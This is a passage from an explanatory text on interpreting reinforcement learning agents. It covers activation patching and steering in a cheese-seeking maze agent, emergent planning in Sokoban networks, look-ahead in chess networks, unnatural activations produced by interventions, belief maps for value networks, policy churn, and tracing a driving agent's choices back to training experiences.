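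This remedy works only if the designers have thought of the ambiguity. In CoinRun, the ambiguity is obvious once pointed out, and moving the coin is easy. Richer tasks may contain many such ambiguities, and randomising one feature leaves the others unresolved. Behavioural tests have the same limitation, so researchers studying a maze agent that had learned to look for cheese also searched its network for a representation of the goal.

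## Maze and Sokoban agents: changing the network's internal activations

Langosco and colleagues trained the maze agent in the same study as the CoinRun agent. In its training mazes, a piece of cheese always lay near the top right corner. When the cheese lay elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, a case of goal misgeneralization. Moving the cheese shows how often the agent goes to each, but finding out what in the network determines where it goes requires experiments on the activations computed between the input image and the action.

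### A concept spread over two units

It would be convenient if one unit stood for the cheese, but training does not require that. Here is an invented network with two hidden units. An agent stands in a corridor with cheese at one end. Let $c$ be 1 if the cheese is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and let $b$ be 1 for a light floor and −1 for a dark one. The network computes

$$h_1 = c + b \qquad h_2 = c - b \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

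and the agent goes right if $y$ is positive and left if it is negative.

| Cheese | Floor | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Light | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Right | Dark | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Left | Light | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Left | Dark | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The agent always goes to the cheese, but neither unit alone gives the cheese's position. When $h_1$ is 0, the cheese could be on either side. The sum of the two units gives its position, and their difference gives the colour of the floor.

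Researchers can try to read the cheese's position with a probe, like the one He and colleagues used to predict where the ball would arrive in Pong. A probe with access to both units would learn to add them and would always locate the cheese. Another would learn to subtract them and would read the floor just as accurately, although the floor doesn't affect what this agent does. High accuracy therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A powerful probe may even compute the answer itself, so researchers compare it with a probe that gets only the raw input.

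To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activations and watch the output. They have three common ways of doing this.

**Ablation** removes an activation, for instance by setting it to zero. When $h_1$ is set to zero, the toy agent is undecided in two of the four situations and behaves normally in the other two.

**Activation patching** copies an activation from one run into another. Suppose the original run has the cheese on the left and a light floor, so the units $(h_1, h_2)$ are (0, −2) and the agent goes left. The donor run has the cheese on the right and a dark floor, which gives (0, 2). Copying $h_1$ changes nothing, because it is 0 in both runs. Copying $h_2$ gives (0, 2), and the agent goes right. An analyst might conclude that $h_2$ encodes the cheese's position and $h_1$ does not. But if the donor has a light floor, its activations are (2, 0), and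 copying either unit gives $y = 0$, so each seems to contribute half the effect. Patching the sum of the units, which determines the agent's direction, and keeping their difference fixed avoids this problem. The sum becomes 2 and the difference stays at 2, so the units become (2, 0) and the agent goes right. Moving the cheese to the right without changing the floor would produce the same activations.

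**Steering** adds a fixed vector to the activations. Adding the vector (2, 2) to the activations (0, −2) also gives (2, 0). In a real network, researchers don't know the right direction beforehand, so they take it from a probe or from the difference in activations between two runs.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and its input is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. During training, the cheese was in a random square of the 5 by 5 area at the top right of the maze.

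Mini and colleagues first looked at behaviour in about 5,200 mazes that had the cheese outside that region and contained a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A simple statistical model based on three distances predicted the outcome in 82.4 per cent of cases, so the layout of the maze partly determines where the agent goes. They also suggest that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the pursuit, because the straight-line distance to the cheese helps to predict the outcome even when the model includes the walking distance. The evidence for this is thin, since dropping the straight-line distance lowers the accuracy only to 81.7 per cent. Across 13 networks with training regions of different sizes, the coefficient for that distance was also zero in three cases and had the opposite sign in a fourth.

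They then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid that roughly maps onto the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. They looked at the grids and picked out 11 channels that were active where the cheese was.

To test these channels, the researchers replaced the activations of all 11 with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, a donor maze with its cheese in the same place should change nothing, and one with its cheese elsewhere should redirect the agent. Over 200 mazes, the most probable move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of cases with the cheese elsewhere and in 11 per cent with the cheese in the same place. Moving the cheese often leaves the best move unchanged, so the other 60 per cent of cases do not show that the channels failed. The 11 per cent is more of a problem, because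 it means that either the channels carry something besides the cheese's position or mixing activations from two mazes disturbs the network.

A second test points the same way. It averaged the change in action probabilities over all free squares in 30 mazes.

| Patched channels | Donor cheese in the same place | Donor cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
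| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The donor's cheese position makes a clear difference only for the cheese channels. But even with the cheese in the same place, patching those channels disturbs the agent more than patching random channels does. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than it should be if the hypothesis were exactly right.

### Sending the agent somewhere else

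To get the study's best-known result, the researchers set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position matching a square of the maze, and let the rest of the network run as usual. The agent often walked to the area around that square and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated how strongly the edited policy favours the direct path to the target. For a path of $t$ steps with actions $a_i$ in states $s_i$, the measure is

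$$P_{\text{path}} = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the right moves. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, it averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

These figures are per-step probabilities, which are more useful for comparing interventions than for estimating how often the agent reaches the target. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the agent would walk a ten-step path without a wrong move only 1.3 per cent of the time, though it could still arrive after a detour. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the cheese must also influence the network's moves in ways the edits did not reproduce. The edits worked less well the farther the target lay from the path to the top right corner. The researchers had also tuned the value of +5.5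 by hand on one maze.

They also built a "cheese vector" by taking the layer's activations at the start of a maze with the cheese and subtracting its activations in the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector in 100 mazes made moves towards the cheese much less likely, but adding it had no effect. Adding a "top-right vector" drew the agent to that corner, but subtracting it did not drive the agent away.

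The cheese vector seems mostly to represent the presence of cheese at a particular spot. If it controlled how strongly the agent is drawn to cheese in general, adding it should have strengthened the pull. Subtracting it looks more like hiding the cheese, since in several mazes the agent then moved just as it did with no cheese present, though in at least one it did not. A vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first.

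### A Sokoban agent without a built-in planner

The cheese channels represent something already in the image. A plan is harder to find because it concerns moves the agent has not made yet.

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled room. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network for such games called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). Its memory is a stack of grids with the same layout as the board, and it updates this memory in several "ticks" before each move. DRC is model-free, meaning its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a search procedure. Even so, it solves more levels if the researchers make it wait a few steps before its first move.

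The benefit of extra computation suggests planning, but it could have other causes. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore set three conditions for planning. The agent must form plans and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence its actions. The researchers trained a DRC agent with three layers and three ticks per move, which solved 97.3 per cent of unseen levels.

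They guessed that the network might store a plan square by square, and trained probes for two concepts:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto this square, or "never";
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off this square, or "never".

Each probe reads only the 32 activations for one square in one layer, so with five possible answers it has 160 parameters. The researchers scored the probes with the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect predictions and drops with both false alarms and misses. They averaged it over the five answers because "never" is correct for most squares. In the second layer, the box probe scores about 0.93. A probe given only the contents of the square scores about 0.25, but this is a weak baseline because one square's contents reveal hardly anything about the future. When both probes read a patch of 3 by 3 squares, they score about 0.95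 and 0.52.

Bush and colleagues used the same method to test whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves. They tried to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead. Probes with 10,240 parameters, which read a whole layer, did only a little better than probes on the raw board. The network apparently stores its plan as a map of the board instead.

### Watching a plan form

Bush and colleagues applied the probes after every tick and drew the predicted routes as arrows on the board to see how they changed. The arrows tend to appear next to boxes and targets, and the routes grow from both ends, several at a time, until they join up. In some levels, the early arrows lead two boxes to the same target, and a few ticks later one of the boxes has a route to a different target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows changed to go round it. When they removed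 a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows switched to it in three of the five published examples and stayed on the old route in the other two. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often each outcome occurs.

The waiting experiments are more systematic. In one set of levels, a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target permanently blocks the corridor. The researchers varied the corridor's length and counted how many waiting steps the agent needed to solve at least half of the levels.

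| Corridor length | Waiting steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

Each waiting step gives the network three more ticks and lets the agent handle a corridor four squares longer. This is expected if the plan grows backwards from the far end at a little over one square per tick and the agent makes the fatal push unless the plan reaches the entrance in time. It is hard to see why waiting would help in this pattern if it only let the network settle.

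Bush and colleagues also report that the probes became accurate during the same period of training when waiting began to help. This timing is weaker evidence, because almost everything about an agent improves early in training.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the plan influences the agent's actions, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Without interference, the agent takes the short one. They edited the memory of one layer while the agent played, adding the probe's vector for "never" on every square of the short route and its vector for the matching direction at the start of the long route. They counted the edit as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tried this on 200 levels for the agent's own path and 200 for the route of a box, and repeated it with random vectors of similar size.

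| Edited layer | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, though their success rates varied widely between vectors. Apparently, almost any strong disturbance along the short route will sometimes push the agent onto the other route. The probe vectors did much better, but part of their success may have the same cause, since the "never" vectors cover the whole short route at every step. Without the "never" vectors, success fell sharply for the agent's own path and less for the boxes. The box results are therefore better evidence that the network extends a plan from an edited starting point, even though their success rates are lower.

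Another experiment avoids this worry because the edit has to improve the agent's play, which random damage would rarely do. In 200 levels with a blockable corridor, the agent fails every time unless it gets to wait first. Bush and colleagues added the vector for "the agent will step here" at the corridor entrance, as if the plan had already extended back that far, and the agent then solved levels without waiting. However, editing the box's planned direction in the second layer did no better than adding random vectors.

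### Accurate probes with little effect

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on their own DRC network and got less favourable results. They used difficult levels from the standard collection instead of purpose-built ones. They changed the activations by the smallest amount needed to bring the probe's output to a chosen strength, and recorded how often the agent acted accordingly.

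| What the probe reads | Probe's F1 score | Edit works, on average | Edit works, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push, per square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next move, per square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box is about as accurate as the one for the agent's moves, and using either to edit the network's activations has very little effect. Within a single network, a probe's accuracy is therefore not a reliable indication of what causes the behaviour. For much of the game, the agent's moves probably follow from the plan for the boxes, because the agent has to stand wherever the next push requires.

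The "best case" column is generous because it counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced it because their edits often failed to make the agent push a box where it would get stuck against a wall. When they stopped editing, the agent usually returned to a better plan. This could be evidence that the network evaluates its plans. The researchers also suggest that the edits may have failed because they changed only one square, leaving contradictory information about all the others in the network's memory.

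The two studies' success rates for the agent's own path mean little without a description of the interventions, because they measure different things. Bush and colleagues succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, but they edited many squares throughout an episode in simple levels with two clear options. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change individual moves in hard levels and succeeded 7 per cent of the time.

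Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent often walks in circles at the start of a level. The decoded plan changes 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times, so pacing gives the network extra time to compute before it makes a push it cannot undo. Making the agent wait at the start gives it extra time in the same way. Six waiting steps raised the share of solved levels by 4.7 per cent, but the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps.

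### The plan in the weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels in the memory of the DRC network and found that they could read many of them directly, without a probe. In a "box moves right" channel, for example, a high activation on a square means that a box on that square will go right. They labelled 59 channels as path channels of this kind and 16 as storing the next move or the positions of objects. They could not interpret the remaining 21.

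Reading the channels directly makes it possible to read the weights between them. The network builds a route roughly as follows:

1. Weights that respond to the image mark a first move next to each box and a last move next to each target.
2. Other weights copy an activation in the "right" channel to the neighbouring square, so that the route grows by a square at a time. Some of these work forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets.
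3. Weaker weights pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which produces a turn. Because they are weaker, the route goes straight on until something stops it.
4. Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels. The same weights that extend a route carry these negative values back along it and erase its last few squares, which gives another route the chance to grow.
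5. Where routes conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

So the weights contain part of a model of the game, namely how each move changes a position. Nobody built this in.

The researchers tested the labels by ablation. At each step, they erased what a group of channels had stored and let the network recompute it from the current image alone. This keeps the activations closer to normal than setting them to zero would. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, and erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent. To control for the number of channels, they also erased 37 path channels picked at random, which cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

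Editing the box channels changed the agent's move as intended in 86.3 per cent of cases, slightly more than the best probe achieved. Editing the agent channels worked in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent for the probe. Editing the channels that hold the next move just before the output had the highest success rate, 99.7 per cent, but this result is the least informative because it gives no evidence about planning when the network has already made the decision being overwritten.

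The best test of the account is a prediction about boards larger than any the network saw in training. If routes grow because activation spreads from square to square, strengthening the weights that spread it should stabilise longer routes. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied these weights by 1.4, and a network trained only on 10 by 10 boards solved a 40 by 40 level. One solved level is a small sample, but the result would be an odd coincidence if the account were wrong. The detailed analysis covers a single network, but a simpler automatic check found the same kinds of channels and weights in four others.

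### What would count against calling it planning

The results mostly support the planning account, though several possible outcomes would have been a serious problem for it. The decoded plan could have been complete after the first tick, which would suggest a reflex rather than a plan built up over time. Waiting could have helped equally in short and long corridors. The routes could have kept running through a newly placed wall, or edits to the plan could have left the agent's behaviour unchanged. The clearest evidence against the account is that the agent missed short cuts that opened when a wall disappeared, because an agent that kept re-evaluating its options would have found them.

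Researchers disagree about whether the network evaluates plans. Bush and colleagues describe the algorithm as a parallel search from both ends that evaluates routes and drops bad ones. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) use "search" only for generating several plans, predicting how good each would be and choosing the best. They found no search in this sense, though they have low confidence in that result. They could not find an activation that held the value of a plan, and the benefit of waiting did not correlate with how many positions a standard search algorithm has to examine in the same level.

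The account from the weights fits somewhere in between. Routes compete and blocked ones disappear, but activation strength decides between them, and nobody has shown that it represents predicted reward. Ordinary Sokoban is poorly suited to settling the question because every target is worth the same. One could train the network on levels where some targets are worth more, the valuable ones are farther away, and there are too few boxes to fill them all. A network that only connects boxes to targets would tend to fill the nearer, less valuable ones.

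### Chess and foraging

Chess provides a comparison in which the game suits the network's architecture less well. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program whose network can suggest a move from the position alone, without the program's usual search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network considers later moves. They selected tactical puzzles that have a single best line and are hard to judge without looking ahead. Patching activations on the squares where later moves in that line would land had an outsized effect on the network's choice of first move. Probes and the ablation of attention heads, which move information between squares, also supported the conclusion that the network looks ahead.

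This is evidence of look-ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, and they give no account of the algorithm comparable to the one for Sokoban. They also chose puzzles that favour look-ahead, so the result does not show how often it matters in ordinary positions. Cruz (2025) reports in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several sequences, but that this varies a lot with the position.

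The network may still play a different move from the one its look-ahead found. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles whose solution the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead fails there or something overrides it. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. An analyst who finds a planning mechanism in a network therefore still has to check that it determined the particular move being explained.

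Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, built ForageWorld, a large, partly hidden world of food patches and predators that is closer to an animal's environment than a maze or Sokoban puzzle is. They analysed agents with methods from neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour, and found planning-like behaviour in model-free recurrent agents. Behaviour and recorded activity can suggest a plan, but as the Sokoban probes show, researchers must edit the activity to establish that the recorded pattern drives the agent.

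### Activations that never occur in normal play

All these experiments have the same weakness as experiments that edit pixels, because an edit may put the network into a state it would never reach by itself.

The toy network shows how badly this can go. Suppose it has one more unit, which is active only if $h_1 - h_2$ exceeds 3, and that the output becomes

$$y = h_1 + h_2 + 5\max(0,\; h_1 - h_2 - 3)$$

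In the four natural situations, $h_1 - h_2$ is either 2 or −2, so the extra unit stays off and the agent behaves exactly as it did without it. The analyst takes the run with the cheese on the left and a light floor, (0, −2), and copies in $h_1$ from the run with the cheese on the right and a light floor. The result is (2, −2), a combination that never occurs naturally. The difference is now 4, so the extra unit switches on, $y$ becomes 5, and the agent goes right. Since $h_1 + h_2$ is 0, the whole effect comes through the extra unit, which plays no part in normal behaviour. Yet the experiment seems to confirm that $h_1$ alone carries the position of the cheese.

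Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, examine how common such unnatural states are. They first prove that patching single coordinates nearly always produces some. For example, if the natural activations for one class of input fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is about $1.41\,r$ from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough patches, some patched points will fall outside the natural region unless it is a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

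They then measured the effect in real networks with three popular methods. One shifts activations along the average difference in activations between two groups of inputs. Another replaces activations with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler features. The third, distributed alignment search, learns which directions to patch instead of patching individual units. With all three, the edited activations were farther from natural activations than natural activations are from each other.

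An unnatural state is not always a problem. In the original toy network, the analyst can change the difference between the units without affecting the output, which depends only on their sum. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless. They call it pernicious when it activates hidden pathways, as the extra unit does, or when it changes how the network would behave in situations that the experiment does not cover. Whether a divergence is harmless or pernicious depends on the claim the analyst is making. Grant and colleagues found that divergence is common, but they say this does not make earlier findings wrong.

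Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for methods that learn which directions to patch: during learning, they penalise edited activations that lie far from natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the divergence from natural activations without making the edits less accurate. A version that penalises only the directions that matter for behaviour also made edits work better on unfamiliar inputs, though only in small artificial tasks. They present this as a first step. It does not directly help with edits made by hand, such as setting an activation to +5.5, because these involve no learning and so there is nowhere to add the penalty.

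The objection that edits produce unnatural activations applies to the maze and Sokoban results to different degrees. It applies most to the single-number edit in the maze, because the researchers chose the value for its effect. Patching from real mazes is safer because each patched channel has values that occur naturally, but their combination with the values in the other 117 channels may never occur naturally. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues found that success falls when they scale the vectors up too far, which they attribute to unnatural activations. This shows that the problem is real, but moderate edits may have it too.

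The effects are specific, which makes a hidden pathway less plausible. Such a pathway could easily make an agent turn right, but it would take an unlikely coincidence for it to make the agent walk to whichever square the analyst picks. The network's weights also support the Sokoban account, as does the 40 by 40 level, which did not involve inserting a plan. For the maze agent, the obvious next step would be to record how large the activations in channel 55 get in ordinary mazes and repeat the edit within that range.

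### Robots that follow instructions

Researchers have begun to apply the same methods to much larger policies, such as vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot. Häon and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for internal directions related to words such as "fast" or "up" in two of these models, OpenVLA and π0. Increasing the corresponding activations changed how robots moved, both in simulation and on a real arm, without further training.

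These models learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than by trial and error, so they are only loosely related to the maze and Sokoban agents. Speed and direction are also much simpler than a plan, and because they describe the robot's current movement, it is easy to see whether an edit has worked. To find a plan in such a model, researchers would have to guess how it divides up a task like clearing a table, without the grid of squares that suggests where to look in a maze or Sokoban.

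## Value networks: what the agent expects, and how training moves its choices

The maze and Sokoban agents output a probability for each move. Many other agents, including the 2013 Atari agent, instead predict how much reward will follow each action, called its value, and normally take the action with the highest value. Saying that such an agent "went left because left had the higher value" is correct but not very useful, because it leaves out which future events the value stands for and what happened in training to make it higher.

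### One number for many futures

The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the return $R_t$ that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_t \mid s_t = s,\; a_t = a\right]$$

Agents learn these values through many small corrections. In Q-learning, the method behind the Atari agent, the agent takes action $a$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. The program then makes the update

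$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, contains one observed reward, and the rest of it is the agent's own estimate of what will follow. Using one estimate to correct another in this way has the name bootstrapping. Suppose the old value is 10, the reward is 1, the best value in the next state is 8, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The target is 8.2, and the value drops to 9.82. The agent received a positive reward and its value for the action still fell, because of an estimate about another state.

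A value also omits most of the information that went into it. If one action leads to a guaranteed reward of 10, and another to an even chance of 20 or 0, both have $Q = 10$, so the value alone can't distinguish the safe action from the gamble.

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) want to explain an agent's action by the future states it expects to reach. They argue that in any environment with more than one optimal policy, nobody can recover this expected future from a trained agent afterwards. In their example, the agent first goes up or down, and then chooses between a reward of 2 and a reward of 1. Both opening moves are worth 2, since the agent can get the larger reward on either route. The starting state therefore also has a value of 2, which doesn't show which route the agent will take.

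That conclusion depends heavily on what the analyst can see, which in the proof is a single value. An analyst who also knows where each move leads, and can look up the values there, can trace the best route after each opening move. The proof also rests on one example, which shows that no method works in general but leaves open whether some methods work in some environments with ties.

With a simulator, an analyst can run the agent and see what happens, but the agent's value estimates may rest on different expectations. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of stored games. It stopped drawing cards too early, apparently because it had learned to expect to go over 21 more often than a player really does. A simulation with the true odds would not have revealed this mistaken expectation.

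### Recording the expected outcomes during training

The remedy that Yau and colleagues propose is to keep a second record while the agent learns. For each state and action, a "belief map" $H(s,a)$ holds the number of times the agent can expect to visit every state and take every action there, with later visits discounted. Its update copies the one for $Q$:

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,1_{s,a} + \gamma\, H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\right]$$

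Here $a^*$ is the action with the highest value in $s'$, and $1_{s,a}$ is a map with a 1 at the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. This map replaces the reward in the Q-learning update and records where the agent was. Multiplying each entry of the learned map by the reward for that entry and summing the results gives $Q(s,a)$. In the gamble example, the map for the safe action has a 1 at the outcome worth 10, and the map for the gamble has 0.5 at the outcome worth 20 and 0.5 at the outcome worth 0. Both actions have a value of 10, but the maps show that they lead to different outcomes.

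For agents that store their values in a table, this match is exact throughout training if both records start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action. This follows by induction, because the two records match at the start and every update changes them in the same proportions.

Yau and colleagues tried the method in three small environments. In blackjack, with a hand of 10 against a dealer's 7, the map for drawing a card showed the agent continuing to draw until it had a high total, with a peak at 20. In Taxi, where a car fetches a passenger and drives to a destination on a small grid, the maps for the two best actions sometimes showed two equally good routes. In Cartpole, where a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, the map was more spread out than the run that followed. Yau and colleagues attributed this to the agent seeing only rough categories of position and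 speed. Although the simulation is deterministic, the same observation can therefore precede many different futures.

The guarantee does not hold for neural networks, because they start from random weights rather than from zero. $Q$ and $H$ also come from two separate networks, and an update for one state can change the outputs for other states differently in each. Yau and colleagues still found the maps informative for deep agents in Cartpole and Taxi, but they acknowledge that the method suits small problems best. A map with one entry for every possible Atari screen would be too large to use. They suggest maps over concepts such as "pinned knight" in chess, but somebody would have to choose these concepts.

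Deleting a belief map would not change any of the agent's actions, so the map is a record of what the value was learned from, not a mechanism inside the agent. Yau and colleagues also use the word "intended", which is a stronger claim. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intended an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome for another action would make that other action just as good. A blackjack agent that draws a card may expect to go over 21 a third of the time. Guaranteeing that it would also go over 21 without drawing would not make that choice just as good, so the agent expected this outcome but did not intend it.

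### How one update changes the choice in another state

In a table, an update changes one entry. In a neural network, it changes weights that all states share. The smallest case has two states and two weights. Let

$$Q(s,a) = w_a\, f(s)$$

with $f = 1$ in state 1 and $f = 2$ in state 2, and with $w_{\text{left}} = 1.00$ and $w_{\text{right}} = 1.05$. The agent prefers right in both states. Now it goes right in state 1, and the target turns out to be 0. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is

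$$w_{\text{right}} = 1.05 + 0.1 \times (0 - 1.05) \times 1 = 0.945$$

| | State 1: left | State 1: right | State 2: left | State 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.00 | 1.05 | 2.00 | 2.10 |
| After the update | 1.00 | 0.945 | 2.00 | 1.89 |

The agent now prefers left in state 2 as well, although it has not been there. The value of going right fell twice as far in state 2 as in state 1, where the bad experience happened. The agent prefers left in state 2 because of an event in state 1, and no experiment on the finished agent would show this.

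For larger networks, the effect of one small update on the value of another state and action is approximately

$$\Delta Q(s_2,a_2) \approx \alpha\,\delta\;\nabla_\theta Q(s_1,a_1)\cdot\nabla_\theta Q(s_2,a_2)$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the target and the old value, and each gradient lists how strongly the value depends on each weight. The dot product is large when the two values depend on the same weights in the same way. This is how a network can learn something about screens it has never seen, and also how learning about one screen can spoil its response to another.

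### Policy churn

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often such flips happen in real agents. It compared the preferred actions of two copies of a network, one a single update older than the other, on screens from the agent's stored experience. Across 15 Atari games, a single update changed the preferred action on about 9 per cent of screens for DoubleDQN and 6 per cent for R2D2.

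They had also asked more than 50 deep reinforcement learning practitioners, including three inventors of the original Atari agent, how many updates it takes for an agent's preferred action to change in 10 per cent of states. The median answer was 1,000 updates. At the measured rate, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action about a million times in the average state.

Schaul and colleagues then tested possible causes one by one.

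| Suspected cause | Test | Churn |
|---|---|---|
| Several actions do the same thing | Offer all 18 joystick actions in every game | Hardly changed |
| The best two values are almost equal | Use a learning rule that lowers the values of inferior actions | Much lower |
| The agent's changing behaviour changes its data | Continue training on data from a frozen copy of the agent | Still high |
| The bootstrapped targets keep moving | Use the returns actually received as targets | About the same |
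| The network is deep | Let only a linear function continue to learn | Much lower |

One proposal is that churn occurs only when each update can affect every state and the updates are noisy. Tests support the first condition well. The evidence for noise is more indirect, and includes a preliminary result that a network learning to classify handwritten digits, a less noisy task, showed no large churn. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) adds that in agents with separate networks for values and policy, unintended changes in one lead to unintended changes in the other.

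The agents play well despite the churn because many choices don't matter. In Pong, about 5 per cent of preferred actions still changed with each update after the score had stopped improving. While the ball is flying away, the paddle can go up or down and still be back in time. The agent may therefore choose up at such a moment only because training stopped when it did. A researcher can easily check this by saving the last hundred versions of the network and counting how many rate the same action highest; if only about half do, there is no stable reason for the choice.

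But churn does affect what the agent learns next, because an update in one state can change the action in another, and with it the experiences the agent later learns from. Agents usually make some random moves to discover new options. When Schaul and colleagues switched these off, DoubleDQN still learned well in many games. When they also let an older copy of the network choose the moves, refreshed only about every 7,500 updates, performance collapsed in most games. The constant flips in the agent's preferred action had apparently been providing the variety that random moves usually provide.

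### What to compare a trained agent with

Which part of training explains a habit depends on which agents the analyst compares. Suppose ten agents train in versions of the grass-sand maze where the floor always matches the side of the pill, each with its own random seed, and five of them learn to follow the floor. Ten more train with all combinations of floor and pill, and none of them follows the floor. The difference in mazes explains why floor-following occurs only in the first group. Within that group, all the agents trained in the same kind of maze, so if one follows the floor and another follows the pill, the difference is due to the seed, which sets the starting weights and the random events during training.

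Results vary between seeds. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, list inconsistent performance across runs among the known problems of online reinforcement learning, in which the agent collects new data as it learns. Yau and colleagues warn that their belief maps describe one trained agent and may not hold for another, even one trained similarly.

Retraining with the same seed only partly solves this problem. When a frozen agent replays an episode, the seed keeps chance events the same. But during training, one changed update can change the next action, and from then on the same random numbers apply to different experiences. The two runs then diverge for reasons that have little to do with the change under study. The analyst therefore needs several runs per condition, even when every random number is controlled.

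### Removing bad experiences from a driving agent's log

Irfan, Khatim and Arief avoid the drift in *D'BEAST* (2026) by keeping the log of training experiences fixed. Their agent drives a simulated car and stores its values in a table. They replay the log from the same initial table in three ways: with every update, without the updates for "bad experiences" such as collisions or leaving the road, and with those updates but without the penalties. The replay with every update reproduces the trained table exactly, so any difference in the other two comes from the edit.

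| Training stage | Full log | Bad experiences removed | Only penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

Each number is how many of 40 test drives reached the goal. In the three other stages, the results differed by at most two drives. Removing only the penalties hurt performance at least as much as removing the whole experience. An agent that drives off the road has usually made some progress first, so without the penalty the update may raise the value of the action that caused the accident.

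Irfan and colleagues also traced single decisions. In one, the trained agent steered left and braked, which it valued 6.14 higher than driving straight on with the throttle open. In training episode 435, driving straight on from the same state had taken the car off the road. Without the update from that experience, the agent valued driving straight on 1.49 higher than braking. With the update but without its penalty, it valued braking 0.48 higher, so most of the experience's effect came from the penalty. Irfan and colleagues examined 47 such decisions. In 46, removing or neutralising a small group of bad experiences made the agent choose the alternative action, and in 25, a single experience was enough.

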